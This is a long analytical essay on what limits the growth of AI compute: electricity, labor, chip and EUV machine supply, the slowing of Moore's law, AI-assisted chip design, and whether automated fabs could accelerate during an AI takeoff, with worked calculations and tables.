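The most efficient gas plants use combined-cycle turbines, which only three companies make. Elon Musk has said that the blades for one turbine he wanted were unavailable until after 2030. Patel says data centres can use less efficient machines instead. His firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generators, which include converted aircraft engines, ship engines and fuel cells. Nebius, a cloud company, already uses ship engines at a data centre it is building for Microsoft in New Jersey.

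Data centres can afford these alternatives because power is a small part of their cost. Patel estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the total cost of an H100 from about $1.40 an hour to $1.50. By the same reasoning, data centres could pay for generators at $3,500 per kilowatt of capacity, more than twice the price of a combined-cycle plant.

Patel also thinks the grid has spare capacity. Utilities keep enough power stations for the hottest days of summer, and much of that capacity is idle for the rest of the year. If batteries and backup plants covered the few hours of peak demand, he estimates that data centres could use about 20% of the American grid, or 200 gigawatts. He admits that regulations would make this difficult.

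Labor may be harder to expand. About 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, so 100 gigawatts built the same way would need more than 400,000 workers. Patel calls labor a "humongous constraint" and expects electricians' wages to double or triple. He thinks companies will respond by having factories in Asia assemble whole rows of servers, with their power and cooling, so fewer people have to work on site.

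### Will electricity or chips run out first?

Patel thinks the chip supply will be the tighter limit, because the supply chains for generators are much simpler. But his figures leave only a small margin. If chip output grew at a steady rate from 25 gigawatts in 2026 to his ceiling of 200 in 2030, output over the five years would total about 460 gigawatts. Cooling and electrical losses add 20–30%, bringing the total to 550–590 gigawatts. If America kept its present share of about 70%, it would need roughly 400. Patel's 200 gigawatts from the grid and "hundreds" from on-site generation could cover that, but only if most of both became available. The actual need is probably lower, since the ceiling assumes that every EUV machine makes AI chips.

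There is already evidence of delays in building data centres. Patel acknowledges that CoreWeave, Oracle and several other cloud companies have sold less capacity than they promised because data centres were late. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calls power "a key constraint".

Companies have also announced far more data centres than they are likely to build. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that only half of the proposed sites larger than 100 megawatts will be built, and that only half of those will reach their planned capacity. 25% of the planned power would then come into use. Developers may propose several sites for each one they need, much as chip buyers may over-order during a shortage, so the forecast is weaker evidence of an electricity shortage than it seems.

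Chips currently look like a tighter limit than electricity, although late power connections still delay individual sites. TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity is fully booked, according to SemiAnalysis. Shilov reports in *Remember his face* (2026) that in December 2026 TSMC's C.C. Wei blamed the lack of extra wafers on a shortage of chipmaking tools, in front of the heads of ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials. If electricity were the main limit worldwide, unused chips would pile up and buyers would have less reason to compete for wafers.

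Musk proposes to avoid the limits on Earth by putting data centres in orbit, where solar power is plentiful. Patel objects that orbital data centres would need the same scarce chips, and that testing, dismantling and launching the hardware might take up six months of its five-year working life.

In a sudden takeoff, a shortage of data centres could for a time limit AI companies more than a shortage of chips. Data centres take less time to build than fabs, so companies would have time to prepare for chips from new fabs. But if AI companies took over wafers meant for phones, the extra chips would ship within about six months, long before most new data centres would be ready. Unless companies had prepared spare sites and generators, many of those chips would sit unused until then.

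## The slowing of Moore's law and AI-designed chips

A better chip can raise the supply of compute without new fabs, because each wafer carries more computing power. For decades chips improved mainly through Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year. He later revised this to every two years.

Moore's observation was about both transistor density and cost, but people now use "Moore's law" for almost any steady improvement in computers. It helps to separate four trends, because they have not slowed together: transistor density (how many transistors fit in a given area), cost per transistor, energy per operation, and the price-performance of AI chips.

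### What has slowed

Transistor density is still rising, but each new generation brings smaller improvements in cost and power. The table uses estimates from *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*.

| Change between generations | 12 nm to 7 nm | 7 nm to 5 nm | 5 nm to 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors in a given area | 2.5× | 1.8× | 1.6× |
| Cost per transistor | −38% | −16% | −4% |
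| Power drawn by the same circuit | −39% | −30% | No change |
| Delay in the same circuit | −26% | −31% | −12% |

The cost figures are rough. The article's own wafer prices and densities imply that the step from 5 to 3 nanometres cut the cost per transistor by about 21%, not 4%. Its sources also date from 2017 and 2019, before anyone sold chips of either generation. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* gives a bleaker account. According to the consultancy figures it uses, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, at 28 nanometres, and by the 3-nanometre generation had risen back to about its 2005 level. The two accounts disagree about whether the cost has been falling or rising, but in neither has it kept falling as fast as Moore described.

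Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, stalled earlier. Smaller transistors used to need less voltage, so engineers could pack in more of them and run them faster without producing more heat. That stopped working in the 2000s, and clock speeds have been flat since 2004, according to Constantin. Chips have since become faster mainly by doing more things at once, which suits AI well.

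AI chips have kept improving. Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has grown about 1.6× a year since 2015. Prices rose too, so performance per dollar has grown at the slower long-run rate of about 1.32× a year. Epoch AI gives two conflicting figures for energy efficiency. One is a gain of 40% a year, and the other is a doubling every 2.7 years, or 29% a year. Its comparison of two Nvidia chips falls between them, with the B200 of 2024 doing about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 1.32× a year. Epoch AI also found that the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while their computing power grew about 4× a year, so compute per watt rose by about a third each year, which is also within this range.

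The price-performance of AI chips kept rising after the cost of a transistor had nearly stopped falling, because of how designers used the transistors.

### Where better AI chips come from

Several kinds of improvement multiplied to make Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, faster than its A100, released in 2020. *Defying Moore* lists a 350-watt version of the H100 at 1,513 trillion 8-bit operations a second, 4.8 times the A100's 312 trillion 16-bit operations. Halving the length of the numbers accounts for a factor of 2. The H100 also has about 80 billion transistors, compared with the A100's 54 billion, which accounts for a factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of 1.6 comes from better design and from drawing 40% more power.

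Using shorter numbers was an unusually easy way to make chips faster. As a rough rule, halving the length of the numbers doubles how many operations a chip can do each second. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, which by this rule allows 4 to 8 times as many operations per second. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Epoch AI concludes that chipmakers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025.

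Smaller transistors help less than their density suggests, because a chip spends much of its time waiting for data. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving a design from 12 to 3 nanometres makes typical AI workloads at most 2.9 times faster, where three doublings would have given 8. Going from 7 to 3 nanometres gives 1.45×. The estimate divides a chip's running time into three shares: moving data to and from memory ($r_{bw}$), arithmetic ($r_c$), and small tasks that keep few of its circuits busy ($r_l$). If new transistors speed these up by factors $s_{bw}$, $s_c$ and $s_l$, the whole workload speeds up by

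$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{r_{bw}}{s_{bw}} + \dfrac{r_c}{s_c} + \dfrac{r_l}{s_l}}$$

For language models, the article uses shares of 26% of the running time for memory transfers, 64% for arithmetic and 10% for small tasks. Arithmetic becomes 14.5 times faster, since the chip holds 6.7 times as many arithmetic circuits in the same area and each runs about 2.2 times as fast. Small tasks become about 2.6 times faster. Memory transfers do not get faster, because memory speed does not depend on the size of the processor's transistors. Work that took 1 hour now takes 0.26 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.34 hours, a speedup of 2.9×. Even infinitely fast transistors would give a speedup of only 3.8×, because memory transfers would still take 0.26 hours.

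The formula matched measurements fairly well. It predicted that the A100 would train BERT, a language model from 2018, 2.3 times as fast as its predecessor, and the measured figure was 2.1. But the 2.9× speedup depends heavily on the mix of work, and the 64% share for arithmetic comes from BERT. A workload that spent 90% of its time on arithmetic and 10% on memory transfers would run about 6 times faster at 3 nanometres. The 2.9× also assumes that memory does not improve. If memory became twice as fast, the speedup for the original workload would be 4.7×.

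Much of the recent progress has come from memory and the links between chips. Li found in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit operations had grown 2.6×, so each unit of 8-bit computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The index behind the 4.6× figure, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), counts memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second.

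Agents benefit so much because they write long outputs one small piece at a time. For each piece, the chip has to fetch a large part of the model from memory but does little arithmetic with it. *RPU* (2026) proposes a chip specialised for this work, with a new kind of high-bandwidth memory that stores less but costs less and uses less energy.

Engineers can probably repeat this kind of gain a few times, though not every year. Faster memory helps only until something else becomes the bottleneck, and high-bandwidth memory is already scarce. Still, forecasts of a "memory wall" have a poor record. Constantin noted soon after GPT-4's release that the speed of ordinary memory had grown 30-fold in 20 years, while processors' peak speed had grown 90,000-fold. If that continued, and developers let the time spent on memory transfers no more than double, training compute could grow only 3× by 2030.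 But this calculation used the trend for ordinary memory, and AI chips have since gained a great deal from faster kinds.

As Moore's law slows, specialised design is the remaining source of performance gains. *Defying Moore* describes Galileo, a 12-nanometre chip designed only for AI. In simulations, one version ran a standard set of AI tasks 2.2 to 2.5 times as fast as the 7-nanometre A100, on a die 40% smaller. The two chips had about the same peak speed, but Galileo kept its arithmetic circuits busier. A larger version was only 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast as the 5-nanometre H100, except at training BERT, where it was slower.

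That is good evidence that Nvidia's older chips left room for better design, but weaker evidence about how much room is left now. Galileo's results come from a model of the chip, while the Nvidia results come from real hardware. Gains from keeping circuits busy are also limited. Constantin estimates that AI chips spend 30–75% of training time computing, so perfect use of the same circuits would make them 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast, and that gain can only be made once.

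### What slower improvement would cost

Suppose spending on AI chips grows 70% a year and price-performance improves 1.37× a year, a little above the long-run rate. The amount of compute added each year would then grow about 2.3× a year (1.7 × 1.37). If short number formats and better-balanced memory stopped contributing, and price-performance improved only 1.1× a year, it would grow about 1.9× a year.

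| Yearly gain in price-performance | Growth in additions with spending up 70% a year | Total growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49× (average since 2023) | 2.5× | 104× |
| 1.37× | 2.3× | 69× |
| 1.1× | 1.9× | 23× |
| None | 1.7× | 14× |

The fall from 1.37× to 1.1× a year compounds, so after five years additions are a third of what they would have been. To make up for this, buyers would have to increase spending by 112% a year instead of 70%, and even 70% growth would reach the limit set by the size of the world economy in the early 2030s.

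For AI-designed chips to accelerate compute growth so that additions grew 4× a year, with spending up 70% a year, price-performance would have to improve by 2.35× a year, doubling about every ten months. On a logarithmic scale, that is three times the long-run pace. If the underlying pace had meanwhile dropped to 1.1× a year, the required rate would be nine times as fast as that.

### Can more research offset the slowdown?

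*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling transistor density took more than 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. By itself, this figure might be a reason to expect AI researchers to make little difference.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, sounds much more optimistic in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). It estimates that each doubling of the resources put into hardware research has historically led to five doublings of computing power per dollar.

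Both findings can be true, because the industry achieved so many doublings. If one doubling of research buys five doublings of chip performance, each new doubling of performance needs $2^{1/5}$, or about 1.15, times as much research as the one before. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, density doubled about 21 times. The effort needed for one more doubling would have grown by

$$2^{21/5} \approx 18$$

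which is almost exactly the increase that Bloom and colleagues found. The match is a little lucky, since they measured density and Forethought measures computing power per dollar. But it shows that ideas became harder to find at a rate of only about 15% per doubling, and that 21 increases of 15% add up to a lot.

Because each doubling is 15% harder than the last, the industry had to keep expanding its workforce of human researchers to maintain the same pace. In the chip technology loop, better chips themselves expand the research workforce. If AI did all the research, twice the computing power meant twice the research, and new chips replaced old ones at once, then one doubling would double the amount of research. The next doubling would be 15% harder, so it would take 57% as long. If the first took 2.5 years, the second would take 1.4 years and the third about 10 months.

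Extrapolated without limit, this simple model produces infinitely many doublings in under six years, so it clearly leaves something out. For one thing, the five doublings came from increasing every kind of research input, including laboratories, test wafers and prototype machines, whereas AI would increase only the thinking. If thinking accounted for 40% of the effect, measured in doublings, then doubling it alone would bring two doublings of performance instead of five. The loop would still accelerate, because it does so whenever doubling the input more than doubles the output. That requires thinking to account for more than 20% of the effect.

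Forethought thinks the returns would probably stay above that threshold, and gives a 65% chance that the chip technology loop would accelerate by itself. This estimate applies only after AI has automated all the cognitive research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and it excludes obstacles such as regulation or war. The chance that chips will actually improve faster during a takeoff is therefore much lower, partly because a takeoff driven by software could end before AI can do the work of a lithography engineer.

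Returns to chip research may also be lower today than the historical estimates, which come mostly from decades when shrinking transistors made them denser, cheaper, faster and less power-hungry. If computing power per dollar now doubles every 2.5 years and research inputs double every five, each doubling of inputs brings only two doublings of computing power per dollar. Chip companies' research budgets have grown quickly during the AI boom, so a return well below five doublings per doubling of inputs would not be surprising, though it could still be above one.

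### How much room physics leaves

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, measures how much chips could still improve in operations per joule. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that today's kind of chip could improve about 200-fold.

A different kind of chip could go much further before it reached Landauer's limit. This is the least energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information:

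$$E = kT \ln 2$$

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature *E* is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Ordinary arithmetic erases bits because its output holds less information than its inputs. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping an 8-bit result discards 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives a ceiling of about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³, so the ceiling is around 3 million times higher, which Forethought summarises as about six factors of ten.

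Reversible computing could in principle pass even this limit, because a computer that keeps enough information to run its calculations backwards doesn't have to erase anything.

A 200-fold improvement would take 19 years at 1.32× a year, or about six at the 2.35× a year needed for compute additions to grow 4×. So physical limits are unlikely to stop a takeoff that lasts only a few years, although improvements could become harder to find long before those limits are reached.

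Energy efficiency is a poor guide to price, however, because electricity is a small part of the cost of owning and running a chip. A chip that used a tenth of the energy but cost as much to make would be only slightly cheaper to own and run. It would lower the cost of compute substantially only if designers took advantage of the reduced heat to add more circuits or run them faster.

Stacking transistors in layers illustrates the difference. Constantin expected transistors to approach their minimum size around 2030, because below a certain size heat randomly switches them on and off. Stacking would let density keep growing after that. But a fab has to make every layer, so a chip with twice as many layers may cost nearly twice as much.

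### AI in chip design today

Chip companies already use AI in their design work, but there is little public evidence of how much better or cheaper it has made their chips. *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) reports that Nvidia is working with Cadence and Synopsys, which make much of the world's chip-design software. Cadence launched an AI agent for designing and checking chips in February 2026. Tim Costa, who leads this area at Nvidia, said AI lets engineers explore many more designs and see how a choice in one part of a design affects heat, packaging and manufacturing.

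Nvidia has also closed a small version of the chip technology loop by running design software on its own Vera processors to develop their successor, Rosa, which is due in 2028. Costa said that in early tests Vera ran two of the main programs for simulating and checking designs 1.5 times as fast as a rival AMD processor. The gain comes from faster hardware, not from AI researchers, and cutting simulation time by a third shortens a project by much less than a third.

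The potential gain from cheap design work is larger than this. IAPS notes that Nvidia and AMD each employ tens of thousands of people, and such costs favour one general design that serves many customers. *Defying Moore* compared possible versions of Galileo and found that they differed by up to 5 times in speed per unit of area and up to 6 times in energy per operation, and that different AI tasks favoured different versions. If AI made design nearly free, a developer could order a chip for each major kind of model. However, models may change while the chip is in production, and a chip that closely fits one model may suit the next one badly.

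Such designs could be made in existing fabs, so they are the quickest part of the chip technology loop. They could also offset a slowdown for a while. Suppose AI-designed chips brought a one-time gain of 3×, spread over three years. This is a gain of 1.44× a year, which would raise an underlying rate of 1.1× to about 1.6×. If spending grew 70% a year, compute additions would then grow 2.7× a year, slightly faster than they do now. After the three years, their growth would fall back to 1.9× a year.

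### Why hardware research needs physical trials

A longer acceleration would need better transistors, memory and manufacturing methods, which AI cannot develop by thought alone. Forethought accepts that hardware experiments must take place in the physical world, which makes it harder to give an AI system automatic feedback on its work. It adds that experts inside the chip companies pass much of their knowledge directly to apprentices, so AI developers have little of it to train their models on.

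How much this matters depends on the kind of research. Engineers can simulate a chip's logic accurately and often get a working product after one or two test runs. They understand much less about how new materials behave or what causes defects over thousands of manufacturing steps, and they learn about these by processing wafers that take months to finish. ASML's research takes even longer to have an effect, because a better lithography machine helps only after ASML has built it and a chipmaker has installed it.

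Suppose one round of improvement takes 12 months of thinking and 12 months of making and testing. If AI made the thinking ten times faster, a round would take a little over 13 months, and progress would be 1.8 times as fast. Even instant thinking would only double the speed of progress, which is less than the threefold speedup needed for compute additions to grow 4× a year.

AI could close the gap by getting more out of each round. Better simulations could rule out bad ideas before anyone made a wafer, and a fab could test more of the good ones in parallel. But test wafers pass through the same machines as customers' chips, so chipmakers would have to give up some output to improve the next generation. During a takeoff, each of those lost chips would be worth more than it is today.

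## Whether AI and robots could speed up chip manufacturing

Existing fabs can make chips with better designs, but wafer output can't grow much without new fabs, new machines, and people to build and run them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots would mine the materials, make the machines, and build and operate the fabs, and the extra chips would run more AI and robots.

Forethought thinks such a loop would probably keep speeding up until it was extremely fast. An engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States thinks that even very capable AI and robots would barely speed up the growth of chip capacity. They disagree partly because the engineer is estimating what would happen in the first two or three years, while Forethought is describing a later stage, when robots already do all the physical work in the supply chain.

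### Why the loop might accelerate

Forethought assumes that robots can build more robots, along with the factories and mines they need. Twice as many robots can build twice as much, so their number grows by a fixed percentage each year. If the robots also find ways to make robots more cheaply, that percentage rises. It could fall if raw materials became harder to extract, but innovation has more than made up for scarce materials in the past. Forethought therefore gives an 80% chance that the chip production loop would accelerate by itself, and 90% if the software and chip technology loops were running too.

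Like Forethought's estimate for the chip technology loop, these probabilities assume full automation and no outside obstacles. They also don't indicate the starting speed, since a loop that grew 20% in its first year and 21% in its second would count as accelerating. Forethought expects AI to automate this loop last of the three, because it involves many kinds of physical work and robotics has advanced slowly.

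The loop would have a lot of room to grow. Forethought estimates that chip production could increase about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and another billion-fold using all of the sun's output, captured in space. The world now adds roughly 25 gigawatts of AI chips a year. A 100,000-fold increase would bring that to 2,500 terawatts, more than a hundred times the energy that people use today. At 1.4× a year, production would take 34 years to grow that much, so this ceiling wouldn't constrain a takeoff that lasts a few years.

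### From directed workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* divides the growth of an automated economy into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them, while other AI systems coordinated whole projects. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold. The best manual workers are perhaps 2–6 times as productive as the average, top firms are about 3 times as productive, and the workforce might double if office workers switched to manual jobs.

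A tenfold gain looks far too high for chipmaking, where a few leading firms already do most of the advanced work. It may also be too high for manufacturing in general. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses American data to estimate that plants at the 90th percentile get about 50% more output than average plants from the same inputs. He attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to things AI could fix, such as poor management. Fab construction probably has more room for improvement. For example, AI-directed crews in the United States might close some of the gap with Taiwan.

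In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. Forethought estimates how quickly their number could double in two ways:

- American manufacturers produce goods worth about half as much each year as the buildings and machines they use. If all of those goods were new buildings and machines, the stock would double in two years. Running day and night under AI management might reduce this to a year or less.
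- A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. But building the extra factories that quickly would be very expensive, which brings the estimate back to about a year.

Forethought's main text estimates a doubling time of about a year, though its appendix more cautiously says the first doublings would take "a few years". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also calculates that a robot would pay for itself in under six months. It adds that such a high return would attract outside money, so the number of robots could grow as fast as factories could build them.

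The third stage is nanotechnology, with machines that build things at the atomic scale. Nobody can build such machines yet. Small things are quicker to make, and Forethought suggests that the machines might double in number within days or weeks, as fruit flies do.

Binder reaches a similar doubling time for the second stage with more detailed data. He starts from government tables of what each of about 400 American industries buys from the others, replaces the workers with robots and computers, and calculates the fastest possible growth if the economy reinvested everything it made. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that output would double every 1.2 years with today's production methods, after allowing for construction delays and costlier mining and energy. If people consumed a more realistic share of output, it would double about every 2.2 years.

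Today's economy could not immediately grow at that rate, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Meanwhile, investors building new fabs would have to bid against those building robot factories for machinery and construction workers.

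Binder's calculation assumes full automation. A person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

### The Samsung engineer's estimate

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* is by an engineer who has spent more than three years developing AI for chip manufacturing. It considers a scenario in which AI able to do all desk work at ten times human speed arrives tomorrow. It starts from a forecast that the world's capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below will grow 14% a year. The engineer estimates that the AI would raise this growth rate by 20–30%, to 16.8–18.2% a year, over the next two to three years, and that capable humanoid robots would not change this estimate much.

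After three years, capacity would be 59–65% larger than today, compared with 48% on the old trend. The old trend would reach the same level 7–10 months later, so the estimate implies that each increase in capacity would come a little sooner. That is plausible, since the engineer thinks AI planning could save 3–6 months of construction, and a quicker ramp to full output could save a few more. But the engineer did not calculate the 20–30% from these savings, and calls it "ultimately a guess".

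The estimate covers only wafer capacity, which is one factor in the supply of AI compute. If wafer capacity grew 18.2% a year instead of 14%, and the other factors kept growing at their present rates, compute additions would grow about 2.6× a year instead of 2.5×.

Chipmakers also seem able to exceed the engineer's highest figure without such AI. TSMC has been expanding its combined 3- and 5-nanometre capacity by 25% a year. That figure is not quite comparable with the 14% forecast, which includes other companies and 7-nanometre lines, but it suggests that ordinary growth depends partly on how much chipmakers choose to invest. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* argues that TSMC is itself slowing the AI industry. If a takeoff convinced TSMC that demand would last, it might build more fabs even if AI didn't help construct them.

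### Testing the engineer's reasons

The engineer's first reason is that ASML cannot quickly make many more EUV machines. ASML makes about 65 a year, though the post mistakenly says 65 a quarter in some places. Each machine takes 4–5 months to assemble, or 7–9 months including installation in the fab.

Assembly time delays each machine, but it does not limit how many ASML can build at once. If assembly takes five months, making 65 machines a year means having about 27 in progress at any time, and making 200 would mean having about 83. For that, ASML would need more halls, trained staff and parts. The parts are probably the hardest to get because they come from specialised suppliers such as Zeiss. AI could help these firms plan and design their expansion, but they would still have to build and equip new workshops.

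The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from making 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. Without such help, ASML already plans to make about 110 in 2028, a third of the way to that target. Machine supply is therefore a strong reason to expect little change in the first two or three years, but a weaker reason to expect slow growth after that.

A second reason is that even with AI, engineers would have to learn from trial wafers that take months to finish. A small change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and some faults appear only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day. Sensors may also miss the signal an AI would need to find the cause of a fault. At the leading edge, this learning has taken one to two years.

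This limits new processes more than it limits extra fabs for an existing process. In a takeoff, chipmakers could copy a process that already worked, as TSMC did in Arizona.

Faster learning also brings only a one-time gain. If AI cut a two-year ramp to one year at every new fab, and capacity was growing 25% a year, total output would rise to at most 25% above the old trend and then grow at the old rate again. The actual gain would be smaller, because fabs already produce some chips during the ramp. Similarly, raising yield from 70% to 90% would bring a one-time gain of 29% in working chips.

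The post also lists physical waiting times. Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength, new equipment has to run for weeks or months to reveal faults, and dust has to settle in the cleanroom. These waits limit how quickly a company can finish one fab, but they don't limit how many fabs it can build at once. The month for concrete is also a small part of the 19–38 months a project takes before production ramps up.

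Finally, the engineer relies on the forecast in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. That forecast looks too pessimistic because investors have waited less time than it assumes.

The post is most convincing about robots inside a working fab. Leading-edge fabs already run automatically, except for maintenance and repair, and specialised machines handle wafers better than a humanoid could. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so fabs would test robots for months before letting them do repairs. Even perfectly reliable robots might add less than 1% to output by reducing waste. But these points have little bearing on robots that build fabs or make parts for lithography machines, where people still do much of the work.

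### Is skilled labor the limit?

Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt (2025) conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of human skills limits how far chip manufacturing can expand over the next decade. This matters for the chip production loop because automation might remove that limit. But the Samsung engineer thinks the supply of technicians is not a serious constraint, since entry-level training can take as little as 8–10 weeks and full qualification about two years. AI could also design better courses and teach more people at once.

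Several industry sources are more worried about labor, especially in construction. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, published an article calling skilled labor a bigger constraint than capital or technology. A large fab site can have around 10,000 workers a day, and qualified electrical and mechanical workers are scarce. McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity* adds that the United States and Europe have not built fabs on this scale for decades, so many crews have little experience and projects take longer.

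A shortage of engineers and technicians could also delay new American plants, according to The Star's *Chip worker shortfall endangers factory revival* (2026). Only about 3% of American engineering students go into the chip industry, and most choose better-paid software fields such as AI. If AI did most software work, some of these people might move into chips instead, easing the shortage. They would need training, but many could finish it in less time than it takes to get a new fab ready to open.

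Zeiss's few mirror makers would be much harder to replace. The first robot would have to learn skills that may not be written down anywhere. Once it could make a mirror to the required precision, other robots could run the same software, whereas a company has to train each person separately. Each extra robot would still need its own polishing and coating equipment.

Negele and colleagues' limit is also very loose. They think more manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to provide more than 10³⁶ operations of cumulative compute by 2034. An H100 running continuously performs about 6 × 10²² 8-bit operations a year. If the world's stock grew 2.5× a year from 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, all AI chips would perform about 4 × 10³³ operations by the end of 2034, or 1/250 of the limit. The stock would have to grow nearly 5× a year for nine years to reach the limit. The study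 is therefore evidence that skills would eventually run short, but its limit leaves room for compute growth to accelerate. Negele and colleagues also consider a significant expansion plausible.

### How many robots could help

Today's humanoid robots could not relieve a labor shortage. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Most could do little useful work, and buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing.

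Humanoid production could rise quickly if robots became widely useful. If that happened at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. The main obstacles are building the factories, which takes 6–9 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, and making precision gears for the joints. Unlike chips, the gears do not need cleanrooms. These estimates leave out any help from robots in building more robots.

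A few million robots would be plenty for building fabs. A robot that worked 8,000 hours a year at a human's pace could replace about four people, so 4,000–5,000 robots could do a leading-edge fab's 30–40 million hours of construction work in a year. A million robots could build 200 fabs at the same time. The robots' skill and the supply of machines to put in the fabs would soon matter more than the number of robots.

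Wartime production offers some evidence of how fast industry can expand when money isn't a constraint. During the Second World War, the growth of American fighter production rose from 1.25× to 2.8× a year. In the cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable to robots, a surge in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. The same effect would raise the growth of advanced wafer capacity from 1.25× to between 1.75× and 2.75× a year, far above the Samsung engineer's estimate.

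Chip production is probably harder to expand quickly than wartime production of tanks and aircraft. Governments could convert car factories to make those, but no large industry has spare factories that could make EUV mirrors. Synthetic rubber may be a better comparison. The United States had to build that industry almost from nothing, which took four years even with huge government spending.

### How delay limits the loop

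Delays slow a self-feeding loop because capacity under construction cannot yet help to build more. Suppose the new capacity that opens each year equals *r* times the capacity that existed *L* years earlier. If *K* is capacity and *t* is time in years, then

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = r\,K(t-L)$$

Once growth is steady, capacity is proportional to $e^{gt}$ for some rate *g*. Substituting this into the equation gives

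$$g = r\,e^{-gL}$$

and capacity grows by a factor of $e^g$ each year. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the same equation. With *r* = 1 and no delay, *g* is 1 and capacity grows 2.7× a year. A one-year delay reduces *g* to 0.57, and growth to about 1.8× a year.

| Delay | Yearly growth, *r* = 1 | Yearly growth, *r* = 2 | Yearly growth, *r* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7× | 7.4× | 55× |
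| 6 months | 2.0× | 3.1× | 5.5× |
| 1 year | 1.8× | 2.3× | 3.3× |
| 3 years | 1.4× | 1.6× | 1.9× |
| 5 years | 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.6× |

Long delays greatly reduce the benefit of starting more fabs. With a three-year delay, quadrupling the number of new fabs started per existing fab raises growth only from 1.4× to 1.9× a year. Cutting the delay to one year achieves almost as much without increasing that number.

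Even *r* = 1 is far beyond what the chip industry can do today. With a one-year delay, it would require installing roughly 300 EUV machines in 2027, about as many as existed in mid-2026, while ASML plans to make about 85.

If compute additions grew 4× a year instead of 2.5×, entirely because of extra wafers, advanced wafer output would have to double every year instead of growing 1.25×. With a one-year delay, chipmakers would have to start 1.4 times as much capacity each year as they already had (*r* = 1.4). With a three-year delay, they would have to start 5.5 times as much (*r* = 5.5). At the end of 2026, the three-year delay would mean starting fabs for almost 1,900 EUV machines.

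The equation also applies only once growth is steady. A takeoff shorter than the delay would end before the first extra fab opened.

The delay could be longer than the time needed to build a fab. More fabs need more EUV machines, which need more mirrors, which need more equipment for polishing and coating. If companies expanded each of these only after running short of it, the delays would add up. AI that foresaw the need could prevent much of this by starting all the expansions at once. Forethought points out that the last steps of building a fab have much shorter delays than making "the machines that make the machines", so automation could help there first.

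### Could the rest of the economy make up for slow fabs?

Binder doubts that chips would hold back an automated economy. In replies to readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he argues that chip production is a small part of the physical capital such an economy needs, so the economy could compensate for long lead times by building more capacity. Delays also slow growth less in his full model than in the table above. When he lengthens the delay for buildings from three months to two years, the economy's doubling time rises only from about 12 to 17 months, because most equipment still arrives quickly.

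One reader thought leading-edge chips could well be the main bottleneck and doubted that even massive spending could quickly expand such a complex industry. Binder said he had not studied chips in detail and that his data might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

The reader's doubt seems justified for AI compute. An input can be cheap and its supply still hard to expand, as the shortage of EUV machines shows. The rest of the economy could raise *r* by supplying money, robots and construction materials, but a higher *r* adds little with a three-year delay.

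Another reader suggested that production of older kinds of chips would be much easier to scale up. Robots might run on those chips, so the wider economy could grow quickly even while leading-edge chips remained scarce.

Binder also argues that jobs AI cannot do would hold back growth less than people expect. If humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could switch to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. This works well for construction and technician jobs but less well for mirror making, which a freed office worker cannot quickly learn.

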